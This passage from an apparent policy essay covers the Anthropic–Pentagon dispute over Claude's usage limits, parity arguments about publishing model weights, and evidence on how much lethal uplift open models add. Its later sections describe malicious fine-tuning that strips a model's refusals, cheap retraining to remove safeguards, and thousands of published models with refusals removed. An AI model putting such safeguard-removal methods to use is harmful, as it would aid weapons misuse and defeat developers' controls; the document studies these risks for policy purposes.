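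Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on the scale of the whole population. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance he was worried about.

### The ultimatum and OpenAI's contract

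On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

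Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

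OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just said that he shared Anthropic's two red lines. In *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once spent two years on leave at OpenAI, reports experts' best guess at how the agreement could be consistent with Altman's statement. They think OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and interpreted it as excluding autonomous killing and mass surveillance, whereas Anthropic wanted the exclusions written into the contract. If OpenAI has misread the law, its restrictions may have very little effect. Most of the contract language is still secret, so the explanation Aaronson reports is an inference.

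### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

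The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation there, weighing financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one.

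The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even if Anthropic's motives were good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked.

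Practically every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading nearly all of them are supply chain risks, but the department designated only Anthropic. It could answer that only Anthropic had refused its terms. That is a good reason to buy from another company but a poor one to call Anthropic a security risk, especially while the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity.

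On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, complaining that the Department of War had decided first and supplied its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

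The court had not announced a decision by early December. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for unrelated business.

### Were Anthropic's defenders hypocrites?

Many people who had called for governments to regulate AI took Anthropic's side. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had been calling for more oversight for years. He replied that people can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for safety and still object if the chief closes them to extract bribes.

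Wiblin is right that Andreessen's charge fails as stated. Someone can consistently believe that governments should test dangerous models but should not force a company to help with mass surveillance, and can apply both principles to every government and company. The charge would work against someone who had said that elected governments should have the final say over every use of AI. Wiblin accepts that people sometimes have to choose between the decision-making process they favour and the outcome they want. Someone who abandons the process whenever they dislike the outcome is applying it selectively. But Hegseth's designation would be no more justified even if all of Anthropic's defenders were hypocrites.

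### Who decides in a democracy?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a more serious objection when he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a term as innocuous as "you cannot target innocent civilians", he argued, requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the term is in a contract, a company gets a say in decisions that belong to the government.

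The negotiations give his worry some support. The under secretary who handled them said in court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An officer waiting on the phone during a missile attack would find that intolerable. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two restrictions, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

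Wiblin accepts that a government may prefer suppliers without such conditions, and says this could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. But he thinks Luckey confuses two ideas of democracy. Voters' representatives should decide what the military does, but it doesn't follow that every citizen must help. He argues that a state is less democratic if it can compel people to work on projects they think immoral and crush them if they refuse. Wiblin also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. This reply is weaker because a government answers to voters at elections and does not have to follow every survey.

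Luckey's objection is therefore a reason for the department to buy elsewhere, or for Congress to decide when a machine may kill, but it doesn't justify punishing the supplier. Even Joel Thayer (2026), who supports the department, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He worries about the uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. The department can reduce that uncertainty by testing each model before using it, as it already does. However, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque to check the way one checks hardware.

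Luckey has his own interests in this debate. His company sells to the military, and since September he has been one of the leaders of a Pentagon advisory project on future weapons, as IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports. These interests may affect his standing to lecture others about corporate influence over the military, but they don't affect the merits of his argument.

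### Selective virtue

Some critics think Anthropic applies its ethics too selectively to present itself plausibly as the military's conscience. It allowed Claude to help develop weapons and attack foreign computers. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection.

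Hegseth's version of the charge, that Anthropic was only showing off, fits the facts poorly. The company risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and it had negotiated privately for months before the ultimatum. Its reported value later rose above $900 billion, but nobody could have counted on that in February.

The critics' version is better, but a supplier that accepts some military uses need not accept all of them. A pharmacist who sells sleeping pills may still refuse to sell someone a hundred boxes. Anthropic also has a reason to treat fully autonomous weapons differently, because they leave no one to check Claude's work and catch its mistakes.

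That reason also applies to some uses Anthropic accepts. Suppose Claude suggests fifty targets an hour and a tired officer approves each one after a few seconds. The officer will catch few mistakes, so Anthropic's concern about reliability applies almost as strongly as it would with no human decision. To be consistent, Anthropic should ask how carefully people check Claude's work in any lethal operation, and refuse uses where they hardly check it. The criticism is therefore a reason to examine what Anthropic permits. It gives the department no reason to expect fewer restrictions, although dropping them all would also make Anthropic consistent.

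### Surveillance of everyone else

In its statement, Anthropic opposed mass *domestic* surveillance and supported lawful foreign intelligence. One reader asked in reply whether the company thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was fine. Non-Americans make up about 96 percent of the world's population.

Anthropic could defend the distinction without naming any country. Every government has more power over its own citizens than over foreigners, since it can arrest and tax its citizens and break up their protests. It also depends on their votes, so domestic surveillance can protect rulers from being voted out. A company could therefore hold that no supplier should help any government conduct mass surveillance of its own population.

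But this only justifies a stricter rule at home. It doesn't justify having no rule abroad. Surveillance abroad can also lead to killings. In 1965 and 1966, American embassy staff in Jakarta gave the Indonesian army lists of communists while the army and its allies were massacring them. Amodei's own argument is that AI can turn scattered records into a picture of anyone's life before the law catches up. This applies even more strongly to foreigners, because American law protects them less.

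Under Hare's test, if Anthropic may help the United States watch the whole population of France, a French company may help France watch all Americans. Anthropic might accept that, or say that it supports only targeted spying abroad, which would be a much better position. Its published reasons don't settle the matter, so this objection holds up better than the others. It shows only that Anthropic should have explained why it asked for no similar protection for anybody else, not that it was wrong to protect Americans.

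### Dissent at Google DeepMind

Google faced the same choice a few weeks later. It had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. When the department threatened Anthropic a year later, about 250 employees of Google's research division and its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines.

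A research scientist who organised much of the opposition also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight methods, so that Google could offer something other than a refusal. The proposal reached senior policy staff, but in late April Google reportedly signed an agreement without using it. The scientist resigned, and by his account the agreement had no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and was weaker than OpenAI's.

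Employees of Google and OpenAI had supported Anthropic in court, and Dean signed one of their briefs. They could consistently do this while staying at companies that accepted the department's terms, because the briefs defended Anthropic's freedom to refuse, and people can support that freedom without thinking that every company must refuse. Dean's position is more awkward because he had also signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. If Google's agreement allows such weapons, it is difficult for him to lead work on Google's models and keep that pledge. He may have argued against the agreement in private or think he can do more good by staying, but neither would change what he promised.

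The organiser had wanted several companies to refuse together, because the department would then have had few comparable models available. OpenAI agreed before Google had decided, which made a joint refusal much less likely. A refusal by Google would still have made the department more dependent on its remaining suppliers, giving them a better chance of insisting on their own limits.

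## Consistency between products

People also accuse suppliers of inconsistency for treating two products differently. Defenders of open weights argue that anyone who accepts encryption, cars or guns, all of which lead to deaths, should not object to publishing a model. Opponents argue that a developer that would never publish a weapon design should not publish a model that might help someone produce one. Both are *parity arguments*, which hold that whoever accepts one kind of supply must accept another that is alike in every relevant way.

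### How a parity argument works

The argument for publishing runs like this:

1. It is permissible to supply encryption (or cars, or guns).
2. Publishing model weights is like supplying encryption in every relevant way.
3. So it is permissible to publish model weights.

The mirror argument has the same form:

1. It is wrong to publish a weapon design.
2. Publishing model weights is like publishing a weapon design in every relevant way.
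3. So it is wrong to publish model weights.

Each conclusion follows from its premises. Most people accept both first premises, at least for encryption, so each argument depends on its second premise. One relevant difference is enough to defeat either argument. The two arguments can't both succeed, since publishing the same weights can't be both permissible and wrong. A parity argument can also backfire, because someone who becomes convinced that open weights are just like guns, but still finds open weights intolerable, may conclude that they were wrong about guns.

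The relevant differences depend on why people accepted the first product. If they accept encryption because it protects millions of people and gives a murderer no new way to kill, a defender of open weights has to show that the same is true of the model, not just that both are software. If the comparison fails, publishing the model may still be acceptable for some other reason.

Lee (2025) makes the mirror argument in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, writing that society must govern models that can manipulate or deceive "like weapons, not widgets". This category is far too broad, because it includes a model that writes persuasive advertisements. An advertising agency can manipulate people in the same way, and few people would treat it as an arms dealer.

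The phrase "model weights" also covers very different products. One model may do little more than edit emails, while another may be able to help a beginner learn virology, so the second premise can be true of some models but not others. Three earlier disputes about publishing something that nobody could take back help show which differences matter.

### Strong encryption

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt messages, scrambling them so well that the police could not read them without the right key. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, so customs officers investigated for three years whether Zimmermann had broken the law. Officials feared that terrorists, drug traffickers and hostile governments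 would become impossible to wiretap.

The government dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's code as a book, which anyone could legally mail overseas and scan into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that such code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court decided to rehear the case, but the government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000, so the court never settled the question.

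The spread of encryption turned out much better than officials had feared. It now protects bank payments, medical records and most private messages. The official report on American wiretaps began counting encryption in 2001, but recorded no case in which it had defeated investigators until 2012. Murderers do use it. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, and Britain's National Crime Agency said that reading the messages had helped it deal with more than 200 threats to life. Encryption must have hidden other plots that the police never read about. But it only hides a murderer's plans, and he still has to find a weapon and use it.

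The restrictions themselves did some harm. For years American companies could generally export only weakened encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of the weak keys in eight days. Twenty years later, computer scientists found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using this weakened encryption.

### Printed guns

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make almost entirely from plastic on a 3D printer. Visitors downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a study of printed guns and right-wing extremists. Journalists and politicians feared that assassins and hijackers would carry such guns past metal detectors. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down under the same export rules that had covered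 PGP, but other websites already had copies.

The company sued, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish. Several states then persuaded a federal judge to block the settlement. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey also made it a crime to give such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the company's challenge to that law. The court held that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything, according to the ruling reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The company had not said enough about its files for the judges to tell which kind they were. It has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, as The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes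 New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reports.

Nobody knows how many people have been killed with printed guns. Police sometimes mistake the guns for toys or don't record how they were made. *Printing Terror* counts 35 cases involving right-wing extremists between January 2017 and June 2024, but in 12 of them the person had only the files. In October 2019 a man failed to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, then shot two people dead nearby. Many of his home-made guns had printed parts but were largely steel, aluminium and wood. In 2020 an American airman killed two people after buying a printed part for making a gun fully automatic, but neither court papers nor news reports show whether he used it.

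The clearest case came in December 2024, when a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The Wire reported that police said the suspect had used a 3D-printed gun, and Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) specifies that the frame and silencer were printed. Everytown campaigns for gun control, but it is right that the designs have improved greatly. The Liberator broke after a few shots, and hobbyists have since published designs for semi-automatic guns that are far more reliable. Anyone who judged the danger of publishing by the Liberator alone would have underestimated what other people would develop from it.

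Most of these killers could probably have found another weapon. The man who assassinated former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 built his gun from metal pipes rather than printing it. Printed guns have probably added few deaths so far, though they matter more in countries where ordinary guns are hard to get. Some people with good reason to be armed have also used them, such as rebels fighting the military government in Myanmar.

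Because of New Jersey's law, Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and turns away New Jersey residents without a federal licence. The law can do little about copies elsewhere online. Everytown cites a 2023 study that found more than 1,000 designs in 2,100 places online. Governments can still regulate metal parts and kits, but this too is contested. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a judge in Texas stopped the government from enforcing a rule on kits against Defense Distributed. The Supreme Court had upheld the same rule in 2025 on a different legal question.

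### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They had shown that the virus might be able to start a human pandemic, and they described their methods in papers submitted to Science and Nature.

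The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, worried that terrorists or hostile states could follow the same steps. It recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. On 20 December 2011 the government asked both journals to do this. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented.

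The board changed its mind in March 2012, after both scientists had clarified and revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that most members no longer thought the papers would help anyone misuse the research soon, because the new viruses did not seem both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The details might also help health officials spot dangerous strains early. Countries where the virus was circulating might cooperate less if they thought the United States was withholding useful information.

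The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. To the six who voted against, Fouchier's virus seemed about as harmful as the natural one while also spreading through the air. They also doubted that health officials could use the findings soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain. The two sides agreed on which properties would make a paper dangerous but disagreed on whether Fouchier's had them.

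The US government accepted the advice in April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reports, and both papers appeared within a few months. No known attack has used them, and laboratories have since checked flu samples for mutations like those in the papers. But the lack of attacks is weak evidence that publication was safe. Even if publication had created a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack every year, there would be an almost 99 percent chance of no attack in fourteen years.

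The affair also changed when officials look at such research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a 2012 US policy that aimed to catch worrying projects at the proposal stage, because it is virtually impossible to stop a finished manuscript from spreading. The policy covered only government-funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins. AI developers could similarly decide before training whether to publish a model's weights and, if so, leave dangerous material out of the training data.

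### Between publishing everything and suppressing it

There are usually options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) sets out five ways of deciding who may do dangerous research and who may publish it.

- **Scientists decide:** individual researchers and journal editors make their own choices.
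- **Institutions decide:** university committees review experiments under government safety rules, but training is voluntary, laboratories need no special licence, and researchers still choose what to publish.
- **Institutions decide under stricter rules:** the government adds compulsory training, security checks on staff and licences for dangerous technology.
- **An independent authority decides:** scientists, security experts and ethicists have the final say over both experiments and publication.
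- **The government decides:** officials have the final say over both.

Miller and Selgelid reject the first two options as too weak and the last as too great a threat to free inquiry. They think either of the other two could be justified, depending on the details. They treat free inquiry as a human right, but think the right to life can override it when publication creates a high risk of mass killing.

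Their best argument against leaving the decision to scientists is that scientists may not know enough to judge the risk. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The danger of publishing this depended partly on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, a related virus. The evidence on that was secret, so the researchers could not judge the risk despite their expertise in mousepox. They also needed publications for their careers. An AI developer is in much the same position, because it knows what its model can do but little about who is planning an attack, and it usually profits from releasing the model.

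Miller and Selgelid would mainly restrict findings that somebody could use directly for harm, rather than those that would need much more research first. If a scientist found an easy way to make a microbe as dangerous as smallpox, Miller and Selgelid would have the finding shared only with the people developing a vaccine until that vaccine was widely available. One drawback is that scientists may avoid a field in which they might not be allowed to publish.

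The mousepox researcher Ian Ramshaw objected that plenty of dangerous information was already public. Miller and Selgelid reply that information scattered through thousands of papers is much less dangerous than a book that collects it and explains how to use it. This applies even more strongly to AI. In *Public Weights?*, the blogger jefftk (2023) points out that an expert willing to answer every question could guide a beginner through work that most people could never piece together from the internet. He expected open models to become such experts within a few years.

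Partial publication may also be easier for AI than it was for bird flu. In 2012 the board complained that there was no workable way to give sensitive details only to the scientists who needed them. AI developers can already restrict access in this way through closed services and research sandboxes.

### Comparing the products

The table divides AI models in two, because the answers depend so heavily on what a model can do.

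| | Strong encryption | Printed-gun files | H5N1 papers | Weights that add little to a search engine | Weights that can guide a beginner to a pandemic weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beneficial use | Nearly all | Unclear; many hobbyists, some criminals | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Worst single outcome | A deadly plot that police fail to uncover | A mass shooting | A pandemic | A crime that was already possible | A pandemic |
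| Skill a misuser still needs | Little to hide a plan; as much as before to carry it out | Some, and less each year | Expert laboratory skill | Nearly as much as before | Much less than before |
| Can defence keep pace? | Mostly, through other kinds of police work | Partly | Slowly; vaccines take months | Yes | Not with today's defences |
| Can anyone reverse the supply? | No | No | No | No | No |
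| Does restriction work? | Badly, and it weakened everyone's security | Better for metal parts than for files | Possibly before publication, hardly afterwards | There is little to prevent | Before publication, if every capable developer complies |

Nobody can reverse any of these supplies, so irreversibility alone can't make publishing weights wrong. Few people now wish they could recall PGP. Irreversibility makes a mistake worse, and how much that matters depends on how bad the mistake could be.

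The share of beneficial use doesn't determine whether a product should be supplied either. That share is as high for the most dangerous model as for encryption, but one person who used the model to start a pandemic could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit to millions of other users.

### Which comparisons hold

An AI model that gives users little beyond what a search engine does is similar to encryption, in that most people use it harmlessly and a murderer gains hardly any new ability from it. Someone who accepts encryption on these grounds should also accept publishing the model. Someone who opposes publishing a working weapon design doesn't have to oppose publishing the model, because the design gives its reader something dangerous that the model doesn't.

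Other models noticeably help people hack computers or plan a murder, but don't enable a beginner to kill large numbers of people. Defenders of publishing these models often compare them to guns, but accepting gun shops means accepting sales with conditions, since a shop can check its customers and refuse some of them. A closed model with monitored accounts is much more like a gun shop, while open weights are more like files for 3D-printed guns, which anyone can get. Many people who accept gun shops reject the files, and they can consistently reject open weights for these models too. People who also accept the files will find it harder to object to a model whose worst likely result is a single murder, especially since the model has far more good uses than the files do.

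Hacking is harder to classify, because one attack can hit thousands of hospitals at once. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), like Mowshowitz, doubt that the security benefits of open-source software carry over to the most capable models. They add that fixing a flaw in a model is often slow and difficult. But defenders can also use an open model to repair other software, so the comparison with open-source software may still hold where they can act quickly.

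A model that could guide a beginner to a pandemic weapon is not comparable to encryption, because it would supply the ability to kill as well as hide the plan. The bird flu papers don't support publishing such a model either. The board approved them because most members thought they did not enable such a weapon, and it said Fouchier's paper should leave out anything that would enable someone to make a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between mammals. Readers also needed years of training to use those papers, and much of the danger of this model is that it would partly replace that training.

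The mirror argument is therefore strong at this level, although a weapon design has little peaceful use, while the same model might help millions of students and doctors. But the developer could provide most of these benefits through a closed service, or publish a version that never learned the dangerous virology. It would then have to justify publishing the full weights by the benefits that those alternatives lack, such as privacy and independence from the developer.

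A model can also become safer to publish if defences improve. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* suggests that much stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs make biological weapons. Such screening would not remove most of the danger once models can substantially help to develop new biological weapons.

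### Road deaths and pandemics

Another kind of parity argument compares the number of deaths from open-weight models with the number from cars. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, yet hardly anyone wants to ban cars. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* gives a very uncertain guess that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The argument is that people who accept 1.2 million deaths from cars can't object to a twelfth as many from open weights.

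Suppose a company invents a fuel that makes driving slightly cheaper but has a 1 in 300 chance each year of poisoning the air and killing 30 million people. That is also 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most drivers would refuse to allow the fuel but would keep driving, and this would not be inconsistent.

One reason is that most people endangered by cars also benefit from them. They drive, take buses, and rely on ambulances and deliveries. Some people benefit less. About a quarter of those killed are pedestrians or cyclists, and most road deaths happen in poorer countries, where fewer people own a car. That is a good reason to make cars safer for them, but it doesn't justify adding another danger. A pandemic would also kill people who had never used an AI model and gained nothing from the model being open, so the developer would be imposing the risk on them.

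Road deaths, like pistol murders, recur every year, so governments can learn to prevent them. Seat belts, safer cars and laws against drunk driving have cut American deaths per mile driven by more than two thirds since the 1960s. The first deaths from misuse of the model might be those of a pandemic, which would leave governments no earlier deaths to learn from.

Each product's benefits also have to justify the deaths that product causes. Cars get people to work and to hospital, and most countries have no ready replacement for them. These benefits can't justify deaths caused by open weights, any more than the benefits of ordinary petrol can justify deaths caused by the new fuel. The essay that gives the estimate argues that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights to reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control.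 Whether or not that is right, a developer needs this kind of argument, one about what publishing the weights would achieve.

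## How much lethal harm open release adds

A developer that wants to justify publishing a model's weights also needs some idea of how many deaths publication will add. Nobody has directly measured this marginal risk. Researchers have measured what open models can do, how easily users can remove the safeguards, and in a few cases how much a model helps a beginner. Police, journalists and AI companies have separately reported people trying to misuse models. But one can't infer an attempted attack from a model's high score on a biology test, or a death from an attempted attack.

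### Building the worst version first

Before 2025, developers of open models mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests the model as released, but a determined attacker will alter it first. They worked at OpenAI and altered gpt-oss themselves before the company published it. They played an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not train one like it from scratch.

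They call the method malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, and it lost little of its general ability. They then trained one copy on biology questions and on searching the web better, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology copy with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

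The altered biology model scored above the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's tests, it beat o3 on one test by one point and scored lower than o3 on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

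The hacking model barely improved. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking, even after this training.

The comparison with other open models is rough. Wallace and colleagues didn't alter those models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and their tools were basic. Even so, trying to build the most dangerous version of a model before release is much more informative than counting how often it refuses harmful requests.

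Few developers have followed. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four standards for testing open models and reviewed 37 open model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

### Open models a year later

OpenAI's result applies to one model in August 2025, and open models have improved much since. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested it on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI had begun treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. The best open models have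 therefore probably reached that level too, and developers can no longer cite the gpt-oss tests as reassurance.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks SaferAI gave it, and none of the biology tasks with dangerous uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help write attacks on software, too.

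Some closed models answer risky biology questions nearly as readily as open ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 open and closed models on such questions, and their refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points. But a company can still fix a closed model's weak safeguards after release.

In 2026 the research organisation RAND tested several open models and tried removing their safeguards. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who led the work, says the models' abilities were quite comparable to the leading models' and that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that retraining a model to remove its safeguards costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. He also says the right search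 on Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models whose refusals somebody has already removed, so most people needn't pay for the retraining themselves.

### From answers to an attack

Guerra also says that getting information out of a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out a biological attack. The attacker still has to get materials, make something that works, and release it, and many would fail or give up.

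A model may still add substantially to the risk, because the chances of success at each step multiply. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk into six quantities, from the number of people with the means and the intention, through their chances of technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number who would die in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year try to start a pandemic. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of making a suitable pathogen, then a 1 in 10 chance of releasing it effectively, and then a 1 in 10 chance that it spreads around the world. The chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 1,000 each year. If a model raises only the first chance, from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the risk of a pandemic triples. If a pandemic would kill ten million people, the model adds 20,000 expected deaths a year.

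But better answers might barely raise that first chance. If most of the ten fail because nobody will sell them the materials, or because they are clumsy in a laboratory, a model that answers every question correctly won't help them much. Estimates of the deaths caused by models that help amateurs, such as the 100,000 expected deaths a year, depend on guesses about these numbers.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two RAND studies. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to plans for a biological attack. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey concluded that current models increase the risk of biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey assessed better models, but they also used a different method and measured different things, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the models improved.

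Trials with beginners are more useful because they include a comparison group. In a study that Scale AI and SecureBio published in early 2026, novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested practical skills by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that resemble parts of working with viruses. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

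Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

The two trials suggest that models from around 2025 helped beginners much more with answering questions than with handling cells and pipettes. That is reassuring, but so few people in either Active Site group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A terrorist might also keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks, and the mid-2025 models it tested are now well behind the best open ones.

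Newer models can also do some of the computer work themselves. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biology software, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. They did not conclude that agents could design anything dangerous, and recommended testing that next.

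### Hacking with a published model

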